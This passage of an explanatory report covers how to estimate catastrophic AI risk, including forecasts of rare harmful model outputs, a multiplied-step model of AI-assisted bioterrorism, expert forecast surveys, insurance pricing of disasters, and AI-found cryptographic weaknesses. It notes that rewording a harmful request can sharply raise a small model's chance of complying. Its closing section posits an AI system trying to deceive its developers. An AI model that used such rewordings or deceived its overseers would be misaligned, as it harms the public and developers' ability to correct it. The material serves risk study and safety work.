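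Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a lognormal fit. Underestimates matter because they give a developer false confidence.

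To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is only a rough stand-in for the chance of any harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated that wider chance by altering a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampling from the altered version, and correcting the result for the known difference between the two versions. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's internal workings.

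They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the chance by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised it from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A test set with only one wording of each request could easily miss a dangerous wording.

The forecast assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source. Even if they do, it can fail when the most dangerous kind of request is too rare to appear in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They argue that no forecasting method can solve this if a model's behaviour on common requests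 reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones.

Their proposed remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. The improvement on the toxic messages was smaller, with a median factor of about three for the smallest Qwen model they tried. The idea is promising for developers because they can change their models, but it can't be applied to terrorist attacks.

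Even a perfect forecast of harmful outputs would not show how much harm they would cause. The study by Angell and colleagues counted an answer to a dangerous request as harmful if another model gave it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an answer could contribute to a biological attack only if it were correct, reached someone who intended to use it and made a difference in the laboratory. In the Active Site trial, AI did not clearly make such a difference.

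Suppose a model gives a million dangerous answers a year and one in a billion leads to an attack. The expected rate is one attack every thousand years. If one in a million led to an attack, the expected rate would be one a year. The methods above can improve the estimate of how many dangerous answers the model gives, but they do not measure how likely each answer is to lead to an attack, or how many people each attack would hurt.

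An AI agent's outputs can lead more directly to harm when it can run commands, move money or control equipment, because a single bad output may do damage before anyone reads it. The amount of damage depends largely on what the agent can access, which a forecast of its outputs does not include.

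## Estimating catastrophe from capability tests and forecasts

A dangerous answer from an AI model is only one step towards an epidemic. Nobody has yet caused an epidemic with AI's help, so analysts cannot estimate the risk from past cases. They can instead split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each one and multiply the probabilities together. Some steps happen often enough to count, and researchers can test others in a laboratory. For the rest, analysts depend on expert judgement.

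Forecasters have to estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Someone skilled enough to make a virus, for example, is probably also better than average at running a laboratory without attracting attention. Using the average person's chance of success at that second task would make the final estimate too low.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built such a model at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. It covers attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five, without a state or terrorist organisation behind them, and epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. The estimate multiplies six numbers:

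- how many people have the education and money to try
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as suppliers' checks and the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release starts an epidemic
- the average number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimated most of these separately for three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology ("biologists" below), people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else.

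The quality of the evidence varies widely. Government statistics on degrees and wealth give a fair idea of how many people could try. How many would succeed in the laboratory depends partly on how long they persist. Righetti estimated that of attackers who put in a month of work, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In the survey answers he used, 85% of the expected successes among science graduates came from people who worked for at least six months. An AI system would therefore help most would-be attackers only if it shortened the work to a few months.

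The share of people who would try is the hardest number to estimate. Known plots suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. For comparison, Righetti used plots against US presidents, which occur about 0.1 times a year per million Americans. Some survey answers were as high as 100, but he suspected those respondents had misread the question. He settled on 0.03 for science graduates and 0.3 for biologists.

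To connect the model to AI, Righetti defined two capability thresholds. An AI system passes the laboratory threshold if, in a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a flu virus within three months. It passes the planning threshold if graduates who use it write attack plans that a panel of national-security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

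Righetti estimated that an AI system past both thresholds, with no added safeguards, would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1.0% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% ranges for the AI scenario are very wide, at 0.15% to 13% for the chance and 1,200 to 305,000 for deaths.

### Repeating the multiplication

One row of Righetti's summary table is mislabelled. It gives 67% for biologists and 33% for the other groups as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but his detailed estimates show that these are the shares who succeed. The calculation below uses them as success rates, along with his 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic.

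| Group | People with the means to try | Able to carry out an attack, today | Able to carry out an attack, with AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic, today | Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 150,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 66,000 | 726,000 | 0.04% | 0.87% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 66,000 | 660,000 | 0.01% | 0.26% |
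| Total | 220 million | 152,000 | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 1.4% |

Someone who took the label literally would also get 0.17% for today, by coincidence, but 2.4% for the AI scenario.

The chances in the bottom row are close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.0%. They are slightly higher partly because his summary table gives the less trained groups better odds than his detailed tables do. Using 26% instead of 33% lowers the chance in the AI scenario to 1.1%.

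The death estimates match less closely. Multiplying 0.17% by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 4,300 a year, more than twice his 2,000. The same calculation for the AI scenario gives 34,000 instead of 14,000. The results differ because the 2.5 million is a mean, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards, while his headline figures are medians from a simulation. The simulation drew a random value for each input from its plausible range, multiplied the values, and did this 100,000 times, and the headline figure is the middle result. His range for deaths per epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million, which suggests a median of about 1 million. Using that figure gives about 1,700 deaths a year today and 14,000 with AI, very near his results.

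However, "expected deaths" properly refers to the mean, because only the mean gives rare disasters their full weight. If the simulated results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, their mean is about four times their median. Expected deaths would then be about 8,000 a year today and nearly 60,000 in the AI scenario.

### What drives the result

Biologists account for about 70% of the risk today but less than a fifth of it in the AI scenario, where science graduates become the largest source. The trial result that defines the laboratory threshold fixes only one of the inputs Righetti changed to model that scenario, the laboratory success rate of science graduates, which rises from 1% to 11%. That change alone would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to 0.57%.

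The rest of the increase comes from his other assumptions. He doubled the biologists' success rate, raised everyone else's tenfold, and assumed that people without biology doctorates would be twice as likely to try once success looked easier. Without that last change, the increase in risk would be about half as large. The assumption is plausible, but no trial of laboratory skill could test it.

The planning threshold does not affect the multiplication. Righetti left the chance of overcoming practical obstacles unchanged because he expected the AI's help with planning to roughly offset the lower average ability of the extra people who would reach that stage.

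For biologists, most of the uncertainty comes from the share who would try and the deaths per epidemic, which each span a factor of 100. The number of biologists and their laboratory success rate each span a factor of 10, the chance of an epidemic a factor of 4, and the practical obstacles a factor of 2.5. Multiplying independent numbers adds the squares of their spreads on a logarithmic scale, so a factor of 100 counts four times as much as a factor of 10. By that measure, the two widest ranges make up about three quarters of the total uncertainty, and better laboratory trials would not narrow either of them.

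Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were similar to Righetti's, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. But they had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates first, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap.

### How much a test result should change an estimate

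Righetti worked out what would follow if a trial found a large effect. The Active Site trial of novices found no significant effect on its main measure. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much such a result should matter:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the signal in a dangerous world / chance of the signal in a safe world)

A signal is informative about a hypothesis only to the extent that its probability depends on whether the hypothesis is true. If AI models would pass a biology test equally often whether or not they could help an attacker, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a pass should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

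Suppose someone thought before the trial that AI was equally likely to double a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks or to leave it unchanged. Nine people finished, four of them from the AI group. If AI made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the AI group was 25%. If AI doubled the chance of finishing, each finisher had about a two in three chance of coming from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four was 10%. The result was about 0.4 times as likely with a doubling as with no effect, so the person's belief in a doubling should fall from 50% to 29%.

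The same calculation for a fivefold effect gives a ratio of about 0.03. Someone who had thought a fivefold effect and no effect equally likely should now give the fivefold effect about a 3% chance.

When someone changes their mind about uplift, their estimate of the risk of an epidemic changes by less. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2% if AI doesn't help novices and 0.4% if it doubles their success. The person in the example would lower their estimate from 0.30% to 0.26%. Even a perfect trial could not change the estimate much, because most of the risk here does not depend on whether AI helps novices.

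### Forecasts based on a written test

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters on how hypothetical AI abilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

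The researchers then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030.

Taken literally, the forecasts implied that the risk was now 1.5%. A person's overall estimate should average the risk with the ability and the risk without it, weighted by how likely the ability is. An expert who held both median views and put the risk without the ability at 0.2% would have given the ability about an 8% chance of arriving by early 2026, the date in the question. After learning that it had arrived, that expert should have raised their estimate to 1.5%.

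Forecasters do not seem to have moved that far. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel later in 2025, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new question counted a slightly wider range of outbreaks. The panels differed, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent. One likely explanation is that experts who imagined an AI system beating top virologists imagined one that was far more useful in other ways too. When o3 passed the test without being so obviously dangerous, the result no longer looked like strong evidence that the risk was high.

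Another pair of answers is hard to reconcile. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live flu virus, lower than the 1.5% for the written test. Yet enabling that many people to make a virus would be far more direct evidence of danger than a test score. The gap may be noise, but it suggests that experts were reacting to alarming AI news in general more than working out how each ability could lead to an epidemic.

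The survey is more useful on safeguards, because it compares the same scenario with and without them. With protections against misuse of AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the experts' estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, so they thought most of the added risk was preventable.

### Forecasts before and after the laboratory trial

The later panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted the Active Site results before seeing them, and 65 of the 77 answered again afterwards.

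| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core tasks, internet alone | 12% | 6.6% |
| Finished the core tasks, internet plus AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. When they learned that it had not, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

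Such a small change can be reasonable. The institute also asked people what risk they would expect after different results in a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group finished, 0.7% if 25% did (a fivefold uplift over the internet group) and 1.3% if half did. These answers lie close to a straight line, and extending it to zero finishers gives a risk of about 0.2%.

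On this reading, the forecasters attributed about two thirds of the 0.3% to causes other than novices with AI. The question also covered laboratory accidents and deliberate releases by trained scientists or states, and a trial of novices provides almost no evidence about those. So even if nobody in the trial had finished, it could have justified lowering the forecast only to about 0.2%.

The starting point is harder to defend. Before the trial, the median forecasts were that 27% of the AI group would finish and that the risk was 0.3%. Yet when asked to suppose that 25% had finished, forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7%. The hypothetical trial was to use later models, and the medians for different questions may come from different people, but the gap is large. As with the written test, forecasters seem to have found a result more alarming when it was hypothetical than when they expected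 it. Companies and governments that use answers to hypothetical questions to set thresholds should allow for this.

The forecasters also differed from one another far more than they changed their own estimates. The middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

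### How far to trust the forecasters

Superforecasters came closest to the trial results, with median predictions of 8% for the internet group and 16% for the AI group. Virologists predicted 30% and 40%, and biosecurity experts fell in between. The forecaster groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Still, the virologists' errors were large, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it was to learn.

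Superforecasters have done much worse at predicting AI progress itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own March 2025 figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 also proved too low.

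Both results could be explained by superforecasters' tendency to start from how often things have happened before and to expect less change than specialists do. This makes them more accurate about whether beginners will finish a long, delicate procedure, but less accurate about how fast a rapidly improving technology will advance. Overall biological risk depends on both questions, so their success on the trial is weak evidence that they are better at judging it. Someone who underestimates how good models will become but overestimates how much a good model helps in the laboratory could reach a sensible figure by luck, because the two errors partly cancel.

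Nobody can check the final probabilities directly. The world would have to go about 190 years without such an epidemic before the evidence favoured a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by ten to one. The choice of panel can also change the estimate greatly, as the much higher probabilities in the Delphi survey show.

AI systems may soon make forecasts cheaper, though not necessarily better for this purpose. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they can handle conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Both of the institute's surveys relied on such questions.

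### Pricing imagined disasters

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps covers only a path the analyst has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look for others. It sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. One team would write detailed scenarios to shrink the last category, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each scenario is. The paper proposes publishing the results and then repeating the process with a new scenario.

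The simplest version of their mathematics is a compound Poisson process, which insurers already use. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t. They occur at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average loss per year is λ times the average Z.

Suppose an agency has estimated the losses from two scenarios. One is expected once every 100 years and would cost $50 billion, and the other is expected once every 1,000 years and would cost $2 trillion. They add $0.5 billion and $2 billion to the average yearly loss, for a total of $2.5 billion. If the agency then adds a disaster expected once every 2,000 years that would cost $10 trillion, the total triples to $7.5 billion. The danger already existed, but the agency had left it out of its estimate. Carpenter and colleagues call this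 kind of mistake the Lucretius problem, the statistician Nassim Taleb's name for assuming that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing that already has.

Adding detail to a scenario makes its losses easier to estimate, but also makes it less likely to happen exactly as written. The underwriters therefore have to estimate the rate for a whole family of similar events. These families must not overlap, or the total will count some disasters twice. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters should also help, because people who have just invented a vivid disaster may find it too believable.

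In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government run such an exercise for AI. Their model is the federal programme that shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with insurers. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The programme costs $4–7 million a year, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

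In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. *TRIA has never paid a claim* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the Treasury estimated the insured losses from such an attack at $14.6 billion. About 88% of that falls in a category of insurance that the terrorism programme was not built to handle. An exercise can reveal a gap like this even if no one knows how likely the attack is.

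But the Treasury exercise asks insurers for the size of the loss, not its probability, so it provides Z in the formula above and leaves λ unknown. *Dark Speculation* would have underwriters estimate both, although they mostly have experience with events that produce regular claims. The terrorism programme has never paid out, so nobody has been able to compare its loss estimates with a real attack. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit also concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters, which would make it much harder to price than one attack in Virginia. The proposal is cheap enough to be worth trying, but it would improve estimates of damage much more than estimates of frequency.

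### Learning from accidents that nearly happened

Nuclear engineers have found a way to get some evidence about how often disasters happen without waiting for them. In the 1970s they estimated the chance of a meltdown by multiplying the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, but they had almost no severe accidents to check the estimate against. In 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to study accident precursors, events in which some of a plant's protections fail and the rest hold.

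For each event, analysts start from the failures that occurred and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed. The commission counts the event as a precursor if the resulting chance of damage to the reactor core is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

A hypothetical group of reactors calls on its safety systems 1,000 times a year. Each reactor has three systems, and each system fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, all three should fail together about once in 1,000 years, but two should fail together about once every three years. If double failures happened every few months instead, engineers would learn within a year or two that the failures shared a cause and that multiplying the individual failure rates had underestimated the chance of a meltdown.

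A similar analysis for biological misuse would study cases in which people got past some barriers before something stopped them. The five cases that Anthropic blocked could be a start, but an analyst would need to know how far each person had got, what would probably have stopped them if Anthropic hadn't, and how many similar cases other developers had seen. The data would still leave out most attempts made with downloaded models.

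Better records of failed attempts would most improve estimates of the share of people who would try, one of the two most uncertain numbers in Righetti's model. Righetti notes that state and local authorities in the United States have no general duty to report ideologically motivated plots they stop. The public record shows about eight ricin incidents in the country this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year had such intentions. If records for epidemic weapons were equally incomplete, an estimate based on known plots would be 30 times too low.

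Reactor risk is also much easier to estimate than AI risk. Many plants share a design and run for decades, so a valve failure from ten years ago is still informative. AI developers replace their models several times a year, and failed attempts with last year's models may reveal little about how far the same people would get with new ones.

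## Thresholds, shared dependence and ceilings on harm

Fitted curves and precursor studies both treat a catastrophe as a larger or more complete version of events that have already happened. They can underestimate the danger if harm begins to spread by itself or many people turn out to depend on the same component. They can also overestimate it, because most harms run into limits that a fitted curve leaves out.

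### When each case causes others

The simplest model of spreading harm is a branching process. One case causes R others on average, each of those causes R more, and so on. The expected total number of cases is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is below 1. If R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

Even then, an outbreak may die out by luck. Suppose the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, which means that everyone is equally likely to pass the disease on and the numbers differ only by chance. Let q be the probability that an outbreak dies out when it starts from one case. It dies out only if every chain of infection from that case does, which gives

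q = e^(−R(1 − q))

At an R of 1.5, the probability q that the outbreak dies out is about 0.42, so it has about a 58% chance of growing until something outside the model stops it.

| R | Average number of cases | Chance of more than 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 1 in 70 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% |

A pathogen whose R rises from 0.9 to 1.1 becomes only 22% more contagious. But at 0.9 every outbreak eventually dies out, while at 1.1 a single case has about an 18% chance of starting an epidemic.

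Self-spreading computer programs have a similar threshold. If an infected computer tries to infect 1,000 others before someone disconnects it, and one in 1,250 has the flaw that the program exploits, R is 0.8 and the average outbreak reaches five machines. If one in 800 has the flaw, R is 1.25, and an attacker who started on ten machines would have about a 99% chance of causing a runaway outbreak.

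To judge whether small incidents are a guide to large ones, an analyst should therefore ask whether one case causes others and, if so, how close R, the average number each case causes, is to 1. R is usually zero for an anthrax letter or a scam email to one company, so even a thousand such cases are almost no guide to an attack that spreads. Persuasion is less clear, because someone persuaded by a chatbot may then persuade friends.

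The 58% figure also depends on how evenly people spread the disease. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, used a formula in which an outbreak from one case dies out with probability 1/R, so the chance of an epidemic at an R of 1.5 is only 33%. That formula fits a disease whose infectious period varies from person to person. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* sets out this formula, the one behind the 58% figure, and a third that allows even more variation.

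That variation can be large. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* suggests that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the spread. With the same unevenness and an R of 1.5, a single case would start an epidemic only about 7% of the time, and ten separate releases would all die out about half the time, so a run of failed releases could be luck. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that uneven spread can also produce large outbreaks when R is below 1.

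Arinaminpathy and McLean studied whether small outbreaks would give warning of a pandemic by simulating an animal virus that keeps infecting people but needs several mutations to spread well among them. In one version, the early mutations barely help and the last one raises R from 0.1 to 2. In one run of this version, the virus passed from animals to people 6,173 times before it took off, and only 0.16% of those outbreaks exceeded two cases. In the other version, R reaches 0.9 before it reaches 2, so larger clusters tend to appear first. The cluster sizes among more than 400 human cases of H5N1 bird flu were compatible with both versions.

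They also calculated how much reassurance comes from N introductions that all fail to cause an epidemic. They took the highest chance of an epidemic per introduction that would still make such a run at least as likely as not. This limit is 1 − 0.5^(1/N), or about 0.7% after 100 introductions. They concluded that further failures add very little information, which is too strong, since 1,000 failures would lower the limit to 0.07%. But the limit never reaches zero, and if the true chance were at the limit, the next N introductions would have an even chance of causing an epidemic, however large N was.

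Small outbreaks are more informative when the disease already spreads a little. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains* gives a formula for the probability of each outbreak size, which researchers can use to estimate R from the sizes they observe. R is roughly 1 − 1/(average outbreak size), so a rise in the average from two cases to five would mean that R had risen from about 0.5 to 0.8.

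### One fault, many victims

A harm that doesn't spread can still reach many victims at once if they share a component. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs them $1 million. The faults could be independent, or they could all come from the failure of one shared component.

| | Independent faults | Shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
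| Chance of a year with no loss | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than $30 million in a year | less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of losing $1 billion in a year | practically zero | 1% |

In practice companies have both kinds of fault, which makes the shared one hard to detect. Suppose that each year every company has a 0.9% chance of a fault of its own, and the shared component has a 0.1% chance of failing. The average loss is still about $10 million a year. In a typical decade the companies would have about 90 faults, compared with 100 if all faults were independent, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The shared component would not fail in 99% of decades. Yet the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss would be one in 1,000 instead of practically zero.

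Insurers try to separate one-off losses from correlated ones. Henderson and colleagues, who sorted claims this way, describe the high cyber losses of 2020–2022 as a run of unusually bad losses at single companies, mostly from ransomware. If they are right, even a few very expensive years need not have made a correlated disaster more likely.

Sorting claims can find only components that have already failed. To find the others, an analyst has to ask what many organisations would all lose if a component stopped working, and how long they would need to replace it.

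### The December 2026 cryptography disclosures

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and verifies who sent them, is one of the most widely shared components. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

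The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had already told the US government about the weaknesses. According to their statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to switch to those standards in several years, and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

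Officials also said there was no immediate threat, but they urged organisations to hurry. On 2 December the NSA, which breaks codes and protects government communications for the US, and two other agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, but said the British deadlines, which start in 2030 with the highest-priority systems, "aren't optional" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

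These statements are compatible because replacing cryptography takes years and spies can store encrypted messages now to read later. The NSA advisory quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. An organisation that needs four years to switch, and whose messages must stay secret for ten, has a problem if anyone learns to break its current encryption within the next 14 years.

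The extent of the weakness is not public. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds. But the NSA does not say in its guidance that anyone has broken them, and it allows a larger version of RSA as a stopgap. Two days before the companies' announcement, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to switch quickly. The companies later confirmed that the weaknesses were real, but not that anyone could use them to read protected messages.

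No one could have forecast this discovery from ordinary breach counts, because it came from an improved ability to find weaknesses that had been there the whole time. Human error causes most data breaches, according to IBM figures that Paoletto cites in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. An analyst could have recorded every stolen password and deceived employee for 20 years without learning whether the mathematics was sound.

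Research results were a better signal. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so neither would have appeared in a record of losses. The attacks showed that AI could contribute to original codebreaking, but not which algorithm would be weakened next.

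A mathematical weakness also takes much longer to repair than a software fault. CrowdStrike fixed its faulty update within a day, but organisations must replace a weak algorithm in every product that uses it, and the replacement becomes a new shared dependence. Some of the new standards rely on lattice cryptography, and on 30 November Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on it. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for current systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

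For this reason, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats agility, the ability to change algorithms quickly, as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. Agility would shorten the time during which a single weakness threatens everyone, but it doesn't make another discovery less likely.

### What stops harm from growing

No epidemic grows for ever, because it runs out of people to infect. If R starts at 1.5, each case causes only one other on average once a third of the population is immune, and the epidemic begins to shrink. People who are still infectious at that point go on to infect others, so about 58% of the population is eventually infected if nobody changes their behaviour. The chance that one case starts an epidemic is also about 58%, because the two calculations use the same equation. A ceiling is reassuring only if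 it is lower than the harm people are worried about, and for a deadly disease 58% would be too high.

Repeated harms can also reach the same victims. If each of ten data breaches exposed a random 30% of a population, the percentages would add up to 300%, but about 97% of people would have been exposed at least once. An eleventh breach would add less than one percentage point. Extending the early trend in a straight line would greatly overestimate the later damage.

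People also limit harm by reacting to it, as companies did when they switched off their computers during NotPetya. In an epidemic, people meet less often as deaths rise. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average, and people halve their contacts once 100 people a day are dying. Each infected person then infects one other on average, and deaths level off. In a model that left out this reaction, deaths would keep doubling with each round of infection.

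This omission caused forecasting errors during the COVID-19 pandemic. Henderson and colleagues cite a comparison of 61 models in which good and bad models differed mainly in whether they allowed for changes in behaviour. A simple model that did so beat almost all of those that did not, especially over longer periods. One British model, from the University of Warwick, significantly overestimated infections. Arinaminpathy and McLean acknowledge that their own simulation also leaves out social distancing and public health measures.

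How much a response helps depends on how fast people can notice and respond compared with how fast the harm grows. If deaths double every week and a response takes three weeks to take effect, deaths will by then be eight times the level that prompted it. If a computer program doubles its reach every ten minutes, a one-hour delay lets it grow 64-fold and a two-hour delay 4,096-fold, unless it runs out of vulnerable machines first. Responding also does some harm, since a company that switches off its computers stops working.

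Some harms give people little to react to. A spy who decrypts stored messages doesn't interrupt anyone's service, and participants in the persuasion experiments were poor at noticing false claims. The reactions that limited NotPetya and COVID-19 may therefore not limit these harms.

### Dragon kings

A very large event may come from a different mechanism than the smaller events in the same record. *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) calls such outliers "dragon-kings". "King" is used because a king can be far richer than the distribution of his subjects' wealth would suggest, and "dragon" because dragons are unlike ordinary animals.

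Sornette proposed the idea to counter the theory of "black swans", in which huge events come from the same process as small ones and arrive without warning. *Prediction* (2010) describes a great earthquake, on that theory, as just a small one that "did not stop growing". Sornette reports dragon kings in six kinds of data, including earthquakes, epileptic seizures and stock-market crashes. The crashes stand out when he measures each as a whole run of losses instead of day by day.

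Even after an enormous event, it may be impossible to tell from the data whether it was a dragon king. Under a power law with tail exponent z, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the size of the second largest is r^(−z). For the cyber exponent of 0.74, the largest event would be at least ten times the size of the second largest in about 18% of datasets. An attack ten times the size of any other on record could therefore easily have come from the same process as the others, even though it would seem to need a special explanation.

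A dragon king is even harder to identify beforehand, when the record contains only ordinary events. Suppose a disease has an R of 1.5, and the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution. The outbreaks that die out have exactly the same distribution of sizes, averaging 2.7 cases, as those of a disease with an R of about 0.63, which could never cause an epidemic. Only the absence of an epidemic points to the lower R, and it becomes strong evidence only after several outbreaks. At an R of 1.5, two outbreaks in a row would die out 17% of the time, but five in a row only about 1%.

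Sornette argues that dragon kings often occur near a phase transition, a point where a system's behaviour changes abruptly, and that this can make them predictable. An R of 1 is such a point. The average outbreak grows from 10 cases to 100 as R rises from 0.9 to 0.99. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he reports that his group warned in advance of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. Those successes are hard to judge without a count of false alarms and missed crashes.

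Financial markets are also an unusually favourable case, because they produce a constant stream of prices that can be checked for signs of instability. There is no comparable stream of data on deliberate epidemics. The method works only if the system approaches its threshold gradually. A virus whose last mutation raised R from 0.1 to 2 would show no such signs, and neither would an undiscovered weakness in an encryption algorithm.

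## Fast-growing or hidden capabilities and the dispute over warning incidents

Signs that a system is approaching a threshold help only if people have time to act on them. The lead time is the time between a usable signal and the catastrophe it points to. AI abilities may grow so fast that the lead time is too short, and a capable attacker may avoid giving any signal. Both problems weaken the common hope that a warning incident will come before any AI catastrophe and prompt a response. A warning incident, or "warning shot", is a limited harm or near miss that reveals a larger danger in time to act.

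### Steps and steep slopes

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the researcher Jan Kulveit distinguished a true step, which jumps from one value to another with nothing in between, from a steep slope, which can look like a step from a distance but has points along the way. If AI ability follows a slope, there will be intermediate systems, such as one that tries to deceive its developers but does it badly. Researchers could study that system, test remedies on it and show it to sceptics. A developer that tested for deception throughout training could notice it increasing and stop. If ability rises in a true step, researchers can learn little about the first dangerous system by studying the last harmless one.

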